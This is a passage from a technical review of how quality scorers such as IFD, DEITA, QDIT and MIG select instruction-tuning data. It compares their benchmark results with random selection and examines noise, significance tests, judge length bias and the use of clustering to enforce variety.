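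The table gives the random baseline's result followed by IFD's. The random results are averages over three selections, while each IFD result comes from a single run.

| Benchmark | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 18.4 → 45.9 | 15.1 → 44.6 | 33.9 → 57.4 |
| GSM8K | 17.2 → 17.5 | 17.4 → 13.0 | 18.0 → 21.8 |
| HumanEval | 27.0 → 29.1 | 26.8 → 26.4 | 25.7 → 27.7 |
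| MMLU | 45.8 → 42.6 | 46.9 → 41.9 | 52.2 → 45.7 |
| BBH | 41.5 → 39.1 | 42.1 → 37.9 | 44.5 → 41.2 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 → 38.7 | 53.2 → 40.0 | 55.3 → 39.5 |
| SQuAD | 83.5 → 57.9 | 83.6 → 46.6 | 81.5 → 17.0 |

IFD gained more than 20 points on AlpacaEval in all three settings but lost heavily on both reading tests. Ivison and colleagues trace this to the sources it selected. IFD strongly favoured ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that makes up less than 2% of the full pool. They note that training on data from GPT models improves AlpacaEval results.

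The extreme result on SQuAD probably reflects how the model wrote its answers as well as what it understood. SQuAD compares the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is two words long and the model gives those words in a 20-word sentence. Recall is 100%, because both words appear, but precision is 10%, so the correct answer gets an F1 score of only 18%. In early trials, Ivison and colleagues saw models lose marks for wordy but correct answers, so they added three worked examples to each prompt to show the expected format. The IFD-trained model may have kept writing full sentences anyway.

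Part of IFD's advantage on AlpacaEval came from the make-up of the pool. About 71% of the full pool is from one source, Open Orca, so a plain random selection contains few conversations. Ivison and colleagues tried a random selection that drew equally from each source as far as possible. With 326,000 examples, this balanced selection scored 43.2 on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.9 for plain random selection and 57.4 for IFD. Balancing the sources recovered about 40% of IFD's gain without using a quality score, and SQuAD stayed at 87.9.

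### Eight scorers on Alpaca

Shanghai AI Lab's *Safactory* (2025) isolates individual scorers more cleanly by using the same selection procedure for all of them. *Safactory* is a system for training and testing AI agents, and it includes tools for scoring data. The developers tested eight single scorers on Alpaca:

- perplexity and a normalised version of the loss
- IFD
- DEITA's quality and complexity scores, each on its own
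- a classifier that learned from human ratings of text
- the FineWeb-Edu classifier
- Ask-LLM

For each scorer, they grouped Alpaca's 52,002 examples into clusters of similar meaning. They then selected 9,000 examples by taking the highest-scoring ones from each cluster, in numbers proportional to the cluster's size. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on each selection and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and GSM8K.

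Selecting data with DEITA's quality score gave the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, 64.9%. Among single scorers, IFD gave the best result on GSM8K, 62.6%. Averaging the two scores' percentile ranks gave 64.3% on AlpacaEval and the highest results on GSM8K (66.7%) and MT-Bench (6.21). The text gives few other raw results.

The main comparison uses averages after min-max normalisation, which rescales the results on each benchmark so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 100:

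normalised result = 100 × (result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)

By this measure, the combined score averaged 98.7, training on all of Alpaca averaged 18.1 and Ask-LLM averaged 14.5. These averages only show where each method fell between the worst and best ones tested, so the large gaps between them don't necessarily mean large differences in benchmark scores.

The published figures let us estimate the win rates behind the normalised AlpacaEval scores. The combined score was the best on GSM8K and MT-Bench, which gave it 100 on each, so its average of 98.7 across the three benchmarks implies 96.1 on AlpacaEval. Its win rate there was 64.3%, and the highest was 64.9%. This gap of 0.6 points corresponds to 3.9 normalised points, so the worst method must have won about 50% of its comparisons. A normalised score of 14.5 on AlpacaEval would therefore mean a win rate of about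 52%, which is below the best result but not a failure.

Ask-LLM's average of 14.5 could come from scoring 14.5 on all three benchmarks, or from scoring 0 on two and 43.5 on the third. Adding a much worse method to the comparison would also raise Ask-LLM's normalised results, even though the trained model had not changed.

Shanghai AI Lab attributes Ask-LLM's low average to its higher scores for long, natural conversations, which led it to discard most of the concise math examples. The lab publishes no counts to support this explanation, and the selection procedure makes it less likely. Every scorer had to discard 83% of the pool, and any cluster of math problems would have kept its share of the selected examples. Ask-LLM could still have lost math examples from mixed clusters, or chosen poor ones from the math clusters.

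The experiment also has no random baseline. It shows that DEITA's quality score and IFD have different strengths, but not whether either would beat 9,000 random examples on any benchmark.

### Does IFD help or harm math reasoning?

Shanghai AI Lab concludes that IFD benefits reasoning, while Chen and colleagues found that it lowered GSM8K scores by 9.3 points. Part of the disagreement arises because Shanghai AI Lab had no random baseline, so IFD could be the best of its eight scorers on GSM8K and still do worse than random selection. But the two studies also rank IFD differently against other scorers. In Chen and colleagues' results for Llama with Tulu 3, IFD scored lower on GSM8K than #InsTag, DEITA, CaR and QDIT.

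The two experiments may have used IFD in opposite directions. The original method selects examples with a high ratio, but Shanghai AI Lab describes IFD as rating an example higher when the instruction helps more, which means a low ratio. If the lab's tool works as described, its experiment selected the kind of examples that the original method leaves out.

This difference could matter a lot for math. A word problem contains the numbers and relationships that appear in its solution, so it may make the solution much easier to predict. The usual rule would then rank many worked solutions low, and the reverse rule would rank them high. But Shanghai AI Lab may have just described the formula loosely, and the published results aren't enough to tell which version it used.

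The pool and the selection procedure could also reverse the result. Tulu 3 has many math examples, and selecting by IFD ranking alone can discard most of them if they score low. The random baseline keeps math in proportion to its share of the pool. Alpaca has a broader mix of everyday requests, and Shanghai AI Lab's clusters limit how far any scorer can change that mix. IFD mainly affects which examples remain within each cluster, so the selection could still include useful math problems even if math scores low overall.

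The Tulu 3 experiment also used a stricter cut-off, keeping about 5% of the pool instead of 17%. Xia and colleagues found that quality-based selection worked better on small pools from a single source than on large mixed ones. On pools of about a million examples, most methods they tested did not clearly beat random selection.

The base model may matter as well. Llama gained 13 points on GSM8K from training on all of Tulu 3 instead of a random 50,000 examples, so losing math data could hurt it badly. Qwen2.5 gained only 4.6 points. The claim that IFD benefits reasoning also has another possible explanation, which is that training on Alpaca may have made Qwen2.5 worse at math and IFD only limited the damage. Chen and colleagues' random baseline for Qwen2.5 reached 80.74% on GSM8K, compared with 62.6% for IFD on Alpaca, though the test settings may differ.

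In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, IFD's effect on GSM8K changed sign even with the same base model. Compared with plain random selection, IFD gained 0.3 points when choosing 10,000 examples from the smaller pool and lost 4.4 when choosing the same number from the full one. With a budget of 326,000 examples, it gained 3.8. At that budget, IFD and random selection balanced by source both scored 21.8, so IFD's gain over plain random selection may have come from a better mix of sources.

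Selecting data by IFD seems to make little difference to programming scores. *LEAD* (2025) tested it on a mixed pool of about 600,000 examples, and it scored 70.40 on HumanEval, compared with 70.24 for random selection. In experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, the differences were at most about 2 points in either direction.

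## How much of the unevenness comes from chance or from the benchmarks?

Most of the gains and losses above come from comparing one training run on selected data with one on random data. Another random subset or another training run would have given somewhat different results, so part of the unevenness may be chance. Some may also come from the benchmarks, which test different abilities. On benchmarks scored by an LLM judge, results also depend on the judge's preferences.

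### How much random selections vary

To measure the role of chance, Xia and colleagues drew five random sets of 10,000 examples for each pool and base model, and trained a model on each set. The table gives the lowest and highest of the five results for OpenHermes, next to the results for IFD, which selected short instructions, and total cross-entropy, which selected long responses. The IFEval figures use strict marking.

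| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, random | IFD | Cross-entropy | Llama3-8B, random | IFD | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.65 to 83.47 | 79.23 | 55.04 | 53.90 to 59.74 | 53.53 | 50.72 |
| HumanEval | 59.27 to 64.33 | 68.48 | 61.04 | 42.07 to 48.99 | 32.41 | 44.02 |
| MMLU | 67.90 to 68.90 | 56.70 | 68.90 | 62.70 to 63.80 | 59.90 | 61.40 |
| BBH | 59.72 to 61.85 | 57.96 | 61.30 | 60.83 to 64.72 | 57.41 | 58.61 |
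| IFEval | 33.27 to 38.08 | 33.27 | 37.34 | 39.19 to 44.55 | 43.07 | 32.90 |

A result just outside the range of the five random results is weak evidence that a method differs from random selection. If the method were no different, its result would be equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth among the six, so it would fall outside the range a third of the time. A result far outside the range is stronger evidence.

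When Qwen2 was fine-tuned on randomly selected data, its MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Selecting data by IFD gave a score 11.5 points below the random average. On GSM8K, the standard deviation was 0.7 points, and selecting by cross-entropy gave a score 27.5 points below the random average. Chance in which examples were selected can't explain gaps this large. Cross-entropy selection even left the model worse at GSM8K than before fine-tuning, when it scored 72.40.

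IFD's gain on HumanEval is less certain. IFD scored 6.3 points above the average of the random results, but those results had a standard deviation of 1.8, partly because HumanEval is much smaller than MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. If random results follow a bell curve, about 3.5% of them would land at least this far from the average of five others. Xia and colleagues' tables allow 120 such comparisons (six methods, five benchmarks, two models and two pools), so we would expect about four differences this large even if no method had any effect.

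The same scorers produced different patterns in other settings. With Llama3, IFD's HumanEval result was 13 points below the random average instead of above it. On the WildChat pool, IFD's HumanEval and MMLU results were at most 0.1 points outside the random range for both models, and cross-entropy did as well as random selection on GSM8K. The big losses on OpenHermes are probably real effects of those training sets, but they are not fixed traits of the scorers.

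The shortfalls also shrank when Xia and colleagues raised the budget to 50,000 examples. On Qwen2, IFD's shortfall on MMLU fell from 11.5 points to 1.8, and cross-entropy's on GSM8K fell from 27.5 to 3.0. A larger selection by the same score should contain the smaller one, so the smaller sets probably did worse because they were too narrow, not because the examples themselves were harmful. IFD still scored 5.6 points above the random average on HumanEval, but the five random results now spanned almost 10 points.

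Each selected set had only one training run at each budget, and a single run can give a very poor result. With LESS, a method that chooses examples by their gradients, Llama3 scored 41.43 on HumanEval after training on 10,000 examples and 17.01 after training on 50,000. The DEITA results include an oddly large gain. Liu and colleagues trained two generations of LLaMA on the same 10,000 selected examples, and MMLU scores beat a random baseline by 13.3 points for LLaMA-1-13B and by 0.1 for LLaMA-2-13B.

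Researchers can avoid reading too much into such results by stating their predictions in advance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored reasoning examples by how well structured their worked steps were, and registered a prediction beforehand that the top 15,607 would beat the same number of random examples by more than 2 points. The averages were 69.5 and 69.0, a difference well within the noise. The smaller, more selective sets that had seemed better in earlier results came from different versions of the data.

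### Why a significance test missed the gaps

Xia and colleagues also ran a significance test on each method and found none reliably better than random selection. The p-values ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, and IFD's was 0.85 for both models on OpenHermes. The test could not have detected the large gaps in the table, so these results don't contradict them.

The test was a one-sided Mann-Whitney, which ranks two groups of numbers together and checks whether one tends to rank higher. One group held a method's scores on all the benchmarks, and the other held the scores from random selection. Most of the comparisons were therefore between different benchmarks. IFD's 79.23 on GSM8K was lower than random selection's score there, yet it outranked every random-selection score on HumanEval, MMLU, BBH and IFEval, because Qwen2 generally scores higher on GSM8K.

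Scores differ so much between benchmarks that even a consistent improvement can be hard to detect. If a method scored exactly 5 points above Qwen2's random average on every benchmark, comparing its six scores (IFEval has a strict and a loose one) with the six random averages would give a p-value of about 0.24, which is not significant.

Opposite effects are even harder to detect, because a gain on HumanEval and a loss on MMLU partly cancel in a method's ranking. The test also checked only for improvements, so even a large loss could not count as significant. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that no method had an overall advantage big enough to stand out from the differences between benchmarks. Finding uneven gains requires comparing each method with the random draws on one benchmark at a time and allowing for the number of comparisons.

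### When benchmarks disagree

Even without noise, two benchmarks could rank the same selections differently because they test different things. Diddee and Ippolito looked for such differences in more than 60 combinations of pool, budget and selection method, all with LLaMA-7B. They compared random selection with selection by AlpaGasus's grades, by IFD, by DEITA and by taking the longest responses.

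AlpacaEval and IFEval are both meant to measure how well a model follows instructions, but Diddee and Ippolito's results on the two were only weakly correlated with 1,000 training examples, and the correlation was nearly negative at the largest budget. A developer would have chosen a different method depending on which benchmark they used. A preference for long answers is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the study used the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. The results may also differ because a model can write a helpful answer and still ignore a required word count.

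The choice of knowledge tests also mattered. Random selection did worst on MMLU, the only knowledge test repeated from AlpaGasus's evaluation, but was competitive when scores were averaged over seven tasks. The differences on MMLU were small. With 1,000 training examples, the listed results for AlpaGasus, IFD and the longest responses all fell between 34.3% and 35.4%, and changing the training settings moved some of them by 0.7 points.

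LLMBar, a third test of instruction following, measures whether a model can pick which of two responses follows an instruction. Models trained on the full pools scored higher on it than models trained on the selected or random subsets. Results from LLMBar alone would have suggested that developers should not select data.

Some of the disagreement is probably still chance. On Dolly, IFD gave the best AlpacaEval result of any method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Dolly is so small that any two selections of 10,000 share at least half their data, which makes a true reversal less plausible. Diddee and Ippolito also repeated the experiments with LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training only a small number of added parameters, and found no useful correlation between the IFEval results with and without it. If the ranking of selections changes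 with the training method, a single ranking is weak evidence about the data.

The scores do carry some information, though. As another baseline, Diddee and Ippolito removed every example that any of the four methods had picked at the 10,000 budget, then sampled at random from the rest. Models trained on these leftovers did worse than the others in most comparisons. This suggests that the methods together can filter out poor examples, even if they are bad at ranking the good ones. It doesn't show that any single scorer works, because the leftovers lacked the picks of all four methods, including the longest responses. An ordinary random sample contains both good and poor examples, which may be why it is hard to outperform.

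Results also differ between judged benchmarks. Liu and colleagues noticed that DEITA's gains on AlpacaEval did not match its gains on MT-Bench. Their Mistral model, trained on 10,000 examples, scored 7.32 on MT-Bench, well above the 6.39 of Vicuna-13B, a chat model trained on 125,000. On AlpacaEval it scored 81.67%, slightly below Vicuna's 82.11%. Liu and colleagues broke down the MT-Bench results by category and found that their model's high score came from coding, math and reasoning, which have little weight in AlpacaEval.

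This difference in what the benchmarks contain affects the size of DEITA's advantage more than whether it has one. Mistral scored higher on both benchmarks when trained on DEITA's selection than on 10,000 random examples, with 7.32 versus 5.89 on MT-Bench and 81.67% versus 56.90% on AlpacaEval.

### When the rater and the judge disagree

A selection method can also fail or succeed because the LLM judge favors different qualities from the LLM rater. The clearest case is *Long Is More for Alignment*, in which Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca and a second model on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had graded highest. GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest responses 3.5 out of 5, one point below the AlpaGasus cut-off. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 1,030 prompts, it clearly favored the model trained on the longest responses, as did Google's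 PaLM 2.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 prefers long responses when judging but looks for other features when grading training data. Their experiment does not establish this, because GPT-3.5 was not the judge. The tasks also differed, since the rater graded single training responses for accuracy, whereas the judge compared two new answers and also considered helpfulness and detail. A long response with a small mistake might deserve a 3.5 for accuracy and still teach a model to answer fully, so a low grade does not mean that training on the example will hurt the model's results with the judge.

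LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, so the model may have won simply by writing more. Zhao and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- **Forcing longer answers.** They stopped the rival models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, which made the average lengths similar. Both judges still preferred the model trained on the longest responses. However, a model that has to continue past its natural ending may just add padding.
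- **Asking for a different length.** With Mistral-7B, they used the prompt to make answers longer or shorter. The model trained on the longest responses beat the one trained on the highest grades even when its answers averaged 158 tokens and its rival's 143. This is a fairer test, because each model wrote its answer in the normal way.
- **Asking people.** In 425 human judgements, the model won 71.0% of the time. The instructions told people to ignore length. But its rival here was a model trained on all of Alpaca, so this result does not show that people would prefer it to a model trained on score-selected data.

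These checks make it unlikely that length bias explains the whole advantage. They don't show how much of it remains after removing the bias.

The size of the gap between two models also depends on how they are compared. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the Llama-2-7B model trained on the longest responses beat the LIMA-trained one 46.3% of the time and lost 28.3%. The same models were practically equal on two other tests. Their win rates against the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval were 3.16% and 2.74%, and their MT-Bench scores were 3.96 and 3.95.

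Choosing the longest examples did not always work better than choosing the highest-graded ones. When Zhao and colleagues selected from Evol-Instruct, a pool of 70,000 more demanding examples, the model trained on the highest-graded 1,000 had a win rate of 4.32% on AlpacaEval, compared with 4.09% for the longest 1,000, even though it wrote much shorter answers. With Mistral-7B and Alpaca, the highest-graded examples did better on MT-Bench, scoring 6.06 to 5.80. On four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with checked answers, Llama-2-7B did about equally well with either selection from Alpaca, although GPT-4 had strongly preferred the model trained on the longest examples in direct comparisons.

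### Which gaps appear again on newer models

Repeating an experiment with new models and new training runs is a good way to tell lasting gaps from accidents. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, reran much of the *MIG* comparison, again choosing 50,000 examples from Tulu 3. They used six starting models, four of them from the Qwen3 family. The table shows IFD's gains over the random baseline, in percentage points:

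| Starting model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.1 | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.5 | −3.5 | −1.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.2 | −5.7 | +16.8 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, already instruction-tuned | +5.0 | −2.6 | −1.9 | +5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.1 | −5.0 | +2.6 | −4.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | +8.3 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −3.7 |

The 16.8-point gain on GSM8K is almost certainly due to an unlucky baseline run. Qwen3-8B scored 70.43 after training on randomly selected data, well below the 83.47 of the smaller Qwen3-4B. It scored at least 80 with each of the other eight selections. The same baseline run was also more than 10 points behind all of them on MMLU, so comparing against it alone would make every selection method seem to greatly improve the model's knowledge.

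Several of the largest losses in *MIG* did not recur in a rerun. IFD had lowered Llama's GSM8K result by 9.3 points, but raised it by 2.6 in the rerun, with the same base model and data pool. On Mistral, DEITA's loss on HumanEval shrank from 30.5 points to 7.9, and CaR's loss of 32.9 became a gain of 1.8. Cui and colleagues suggest that their results differ because of hardware or packing, which joins several examples into one training sequence. If such details can remove a 30-point loss, the scorer's choice of data could not have caused it alone.

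As in *MIG*, HumanEval results dropped sharply with ZIP, which uses no quality score. This time, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 36.59 with ZIP and 76.83 with random selection.

Very small budgets do seem to produce real gaps on newer models. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) trained OLMo 2 7B on subsets of 50,000 Tulu 3 examples. With only 500 examples, the model trained on those with the highest perplexity scored 61.6 on MMLU, slightly above the 60.9 for random selection. But it scored 11.5 on BBH and 6.5 on HumanEval, where random selection gave 47.4 and 30.8.

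The format of the answers may explain this. Liu and colleagues found that high-perplexity responses are often very short, and MMLU answers are a single letter, while BBH and HumanEval need longer ones. With 2,500 examples, scores recovered to 47.2 on BBH and 30.3 on HumanEval, so selecting more data by the same rule reversed most of the drop, as it did in Xia and colleagues' experiments.

Some smaller gains also recur. DEITA beat random selection on GSM8K with all six of Cui and colleagues' starting models, by 0.5 to 4.2 points excluding the faulty Qwen3-8B baseline. It also gained on two of the three models trained on Tulu 3 data in *MIG*. Each gain is small enough to be chance, but together they suggest that DEITA's selection from this pool helps with math.

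Another experiment by Cui and colleagues separates quality from length. They selected training data for Qwen3-4B either by DEITA's quality score alone or at random, with the same number of examples from each of 40 length ranges, and trained the model three times on each selection. Selecting by quality score instead of at random raised the judged average from 38.22 to 39.86 and the checked average from 75.06 to 76.41. The judged gain is several times larger than its uncertainty. The checked gain is less certain because the three random runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

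The most consistent gap is between AlpacaEval and IFEval. IFD raised AlpacaEval results and lowered IFEval results on all six models, as it had on Llama in *MIG*. CaR did the same on all six models and in all five comparisons in *MIG*. DEITA had no consistent effect on IFEval in either study.

These comparisons are not fully independent. Cui and colleagues probably trained their six models on the same subsets, so one unusually good random set could have made the selected subsets look worse on IFEval for all six. Two of their AlpacaEval results for Mistral, 5.84 for random selection and 11.93 for CaR, are identical to those in *MIG*, so they may not be new measurements. Chance is still a poor explanation for a pattern that two groups found with two scorers and several model families. Judge bias can't explain the losses on IFEval either, because a program scores that benchmark.

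The size of the AlpacaEval gains is harder to establish. Every AlpacaEval result in the two studies' comparisons of IFD with random selection corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 805, which suggests that neither study adjusted for length. IFD raised Mistral's wins from 47 to 114, far more than chance would produce, but an unknown share of that increase may reflect longer answers rather than better ones. Qwen3-1.7B's wins rose only from 13 to 22, which could be due to chance.

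## Do combined scores or enforced variety even out the gains?

Combining scores and enforcing variety can both even out the gains, but neither does so reliably. Averaging two scores cancels the preferences that differ between them and leaves the ones they share. Enforcing variety stops a scorer from discarding most of one kind of task. It has reversed some very large losses, though often by returning results to the level of random selection. A method called MIG produces the most even gains, which depend partly on its settings.

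### Averaging two scores

The combined score that did best overall in Shanghai AI Lab's comparison on Alpaca is called DataElf. It uses IFD and DEITA's quality score, whose raw values are on different scales. IFD mostly falls between 0 and 1, while DEITA's scores run from 1 to 6, so a plain average would mostly follow DEITA. Shanghai AI Lab therefore converts each score to a percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of the pool that scores lower, and averages the two ranks. These ranks are invented:

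| Example | IFD rank | DEITA quality rank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 98 | 69 |
| B | 94 | 36 | 65 |
| C | 80 | 78 | 79 |
| D | 88 | 90 | 89 |

DataElf's experiment kept 9,000 of 52,002 examples, or 17%. If the two ranks were unrelated, a single ranking would need a cut-off of about 71 to keep that share. Example C would pass, but A and B would not, although each is near the top on one score. An example with a perfect rank on one score would need a rank of at least 41 on the other. If the budget were 1% of the pool, that minimum would rise to 86, so a small budget keeps only examples that both scorers rate highly.

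Example D shows the limit of this approach. Suppose it is long and repetitive, and both scorers favour long responses. It then comes first, and averaging does nothing to correct the mistake. If each score is the sum of true value *q*, a bonus *b* for the type of example and an error *e*, the average of two scores is:

average = *q* + (*b*₁ + *b*₂) / 2 + (*e*₁ + *e*₂) / 2

Averaging two scorers' scores partly cancels their independent errors. When *q* and *e* vary equally, an example that one scorer places 2 points above the average for its type is really about 1 point better. If two scorers' average places it 2 points above, it is about 1.33 points better. Averaging also cancels opposite bonuses, but a bonus that both scorers give stays at full size.

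Averaging scores can slightly increase the effect of a bias they share, because it reduces the random errors that had partly masked the bias. In the imaginary pool of half chat and half math examples, a bias of 0.5 points left math with 26% of the top 5%. Averaging two scores that both have this bias would lower math's share to about 23%.

In Shanghai AI Lab's experiment, the combination seems to have kept the strengths of both parts, since it beat IFD on GSM8K and nearly matched DEITA's quality score on AlpacaEval. However, the lab tested only one base model on one data pool, included no random baseline, and did not use IFEval or HumanEval.

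The choice of scores may have inflated the result. Eight scorers can form 28 pairs, and this pair combines the scorer that did best on AlpacaEval with the one that did best on GSM8K. If the lab chose them after seeing those results, the advantage would probably be smaller on other benchmarks.

### Taking the best examples from each cluster

A developer can also limit a scorer's influence by setting a quota for each cluster of similar examples. When Shanghai AI Lab did this, scorers used alone still had different strengths. A quota fixes how many examples come from each cluster, but the wordiest answers within each cluster can still score highest.

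Xia and colleagues tested the effect of clustering directly. They chose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes by score alone, then repeated the selection by taking the higher-scoring examples within each cluster. The table shows each result minus the average of five random selections, in percentage points:

| Model and scorer | Clusters | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | BBH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
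| Qwen2-7B, IFD | No | −3.4 | +6.3 | −11.5 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, IFD | Yes | −3.8 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −5.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, cross-entropy | No | −27.5 | −1.1 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, cross-entropy | Yes | −1.5 | −2.9 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Llama3-8B, IFD | No | −3.7 | −13.2 | −3.3 | −5.6 | +0.4 |
| Llama3-8B, IFD | Yes | +1.7 | −5.3 | −0.2 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Llama3-8B, cross-entropy | No | −6.5 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −4.4 | −9.7 |
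| Llama3-8B, cross-entropy | Yes | +4.4 | +2.7 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −3.6 |

Clustering cut the largest loss by about half or more in all four cases. With cross-entropy and Qwen2, the GSM8K result rose from 55.04 to 81.12, close to the random average of 82.59. The training sets still came from the same pool and scorer, so the original loss probably came from the mix of examples that cross-entropy selected.

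For IFD on Qwen2, clustering evened out the results but slightly lowered the average, from 55.13 to 54.60. The loss on MMLU almost disappeared, but so did the gain on HumanEval, and the IFEval result got worse.

Xia and colleagues also applied clustering to two other methods, SelectIT and LESS. Across the four methods and two models, clustering raised six of the eight averages, but all eight remained below the average for random selection. They conclude that variety matters more than quality, but the results better support the narrower conclusion that these scorers chose a worse mix of examples than the pool already had, and that clustering restored much of the original mix but left the scores with no overall advantage.

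### Rewarding coverage of the pool

Instead of setting quotas, a selection method can give credit for variety each time it picks an example. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, proposed such a method, QDIT. It measures how well a selected set *A* covers the pool:

coverage(*A*) = Σ similarity(*v*, the closest example in *A*), summed over every example *v* in the pool

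The similarity compares the meanings of two instructions. At each step, QDIT picks the example with the highest value of:

(1 − α) × increase in coverage + α × quality

With α = 1, this ranks examples by quality alone, and with α = 0 it ignores quality. Most of the experiments used 0.7.

Suppose a pool has four travel questions and two math problems, with a similarity of 0.9 between examples of the same kind and 0.1 between examples of different kinds. Once QDIT has picked a travel question, a second one would add only 0.1 to the coverage, while a math problem would add 1.7. If the second travel question has a quality of 5 and the math problem 4.5, their totals with α = 0.7 are 3.53 and 3.66, so QDIT picks the math problem. If the math problem's quality were 4, its total would be 3.31, and QDIT would pick the travel question.

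After that pick, the second math problem would also add only 0.1. Each new pick can add less coverage as the set grows, so later picks depend more on quality. Coverage also depends on the make-up of the pool. A rare kind of task contributes few terms to the sum, so QDIT gains little from selecting many examples of it.

Bukharin and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on selections of 1,000 to 10,000 examples from five pools. The quality scores came from ChatGPT's AlpaGasus grades for Alpaca and from a reward model for the others. Claude 2 then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. They report a winning score:

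winning score = 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons

A score of 1 means that the two models did equally well. The second figure in each cell is for the hardest 10% of prompts, which a reward model identified from the quality of the answers:

| Pool | Random | Quality alone | QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1.138 / 1.074 | 1.224 / 1.175 | 1.226 / 1.280 |
| Mixed | 0.899 / 0.940 | 0.959 / 0.989 | 0.987 / 0.973 |
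| LMSYS | 1.113 / 1.057 | 1.198 / 1.052 | 1.224 / 1.149 |
| Alpaca | 0.929 / 0.931 | 0.920 / 0.873 | 1.026 / 0.924 |
| Dolly | 0.640 / 0.632 | 0.710 / 0.681 | 0.739 / 0.742 |

Selecting by quality alone improved the overall score on four of the five pools but lowered the score on the hardest prompts for LMSYS and Alpaca. The drop for LMSYS is too small to mean much. QDIT did better than quality alone on the hardest prompts for every pool except Mixed. It also had the highest overall score on all five pools, though barely on UltraChat.

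Six checked benchmarks show more directly whether QDIT makes the gains more even. They include LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and SciQ, which has multiple-choice science questions. The table shows gains over random selection for two of the pools:

| Benchmark | UltraChat, quality alone | UltraChat, QDIT | Alpaca, quality alone | Alpaca, QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
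| MMLU | +3.3 | +4.0 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| BBH | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| ARC | +2.0 | +2.4 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| DROP | −9.2 | +0.5 | −6.7 | +0.7 |
| LAMBADA | +0.6 | 0.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| SciQ | +0.4 | +1.4 | −4.3 | −2.9 |

Selecting by quality alone caused a large loss on DROP, the reading comprehension test, with both pools, and QDIT removed that loss. On UltraChat, QDIT also kept the gain on MMLU, so it did more than return the results to the random baseline. The other three pools had no such loss, and QDIT made less difference there to how even the gains were.

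None of these six benchmarks tests programming or whether a model follows stated requirements. On IFEval, which does test the latter, QDIT later scored below random selection in all five comparisons in *MIG*, so selecting examples that cover the pool does not prevent that loss.

How a method enforces variety also matters. Bukharin and colleagues tried skipping examples too similar to ones already chosen, as DEITA does, and taking equal numbers from each cluster. Both variants were slightly worse than QDIT on average and often much worse on the hardest prompts. Skipping near-copies removes repetition but doesn't ensure that the chosen set covers the pool. Equal quotas force the method to take poor examples from clusters that have few good ones.

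### Diminishing returns for each label

*MIG* measures variety with labels instead of similarity between whole instructions. Chen and colleagues first use a tagging model to give each example labels for its topic and type of task, and DEITA's scorers to give it a quality score. For Tulu 3, this produced a set of 4,531 labels. The selection then works as follows:

1. Build a graph in which each label is a point, and link two labels if their similarity is at least 0.9.
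2. Credit each example's quality score to all of its labels, and pass part of each credit on to linked labels.
3. Add up the credit that each label has received from the examples chosen so far, and raise this total to the power of 0.8.
4. Pick the example that would most increase the sum of these values over all labels, then repeat until the budget runs out.

The links stop the method from treating near-synonyms as separate subjects. For example, a label with one link, of similarity 0.9, keeps 53% of its credit and passes 47% to the linked label.

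The power of 0.8 gives each label diminishing returns. Adding 10 points of credit to an empty label increases the sum by 6.3, but adding them to a label that already has 100 increases it by 3.2, and to one that has 1,000, by 2.0. After the first few examples the decline is slow, since a label's total has to grow 32-fold before further credit adds half as much to the sum. An example with a much higher quality score can therefore still be selected even if its label already has a lot of credit.

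Because the formula gives an example credit under each of its labels, one with six labels can outrank an equally good one with two. This could favour complicated requests and long conversations, as counting tags does in #InsTag.

The table shows MIG's gains over random selection in five settings, with MT-Bench and WildBench differences converted to a 100-point scale:

| Benchmark | Llama, Tulu 3 | Mistral, Tulu 3 | Qwen2.5, Tulu 3 | Llama, OpenHermes | Llama, X_sota |
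|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | +6.1 | +7.8 | +1.2 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| MT-Bench | +2.6 | +3.3 | +3.6 | +5.4 | +3.8 |
| WildBench | +2.2 | +3.4 | +1.8 | +6.9 | +3.6 |
| GSM8K | +1.7 | +0.6 | +3.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| HumanEval | +6.7 | +3.0 | +0.6 | −4.3 | +1.2 |
| IFEval | +4.1 | −0.7 | +3.7 | +0.4 | −2.4 |
| MMLU | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +12.6 | −0.1 |
| BBH | +1.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 | +3.1 | −6.2 |
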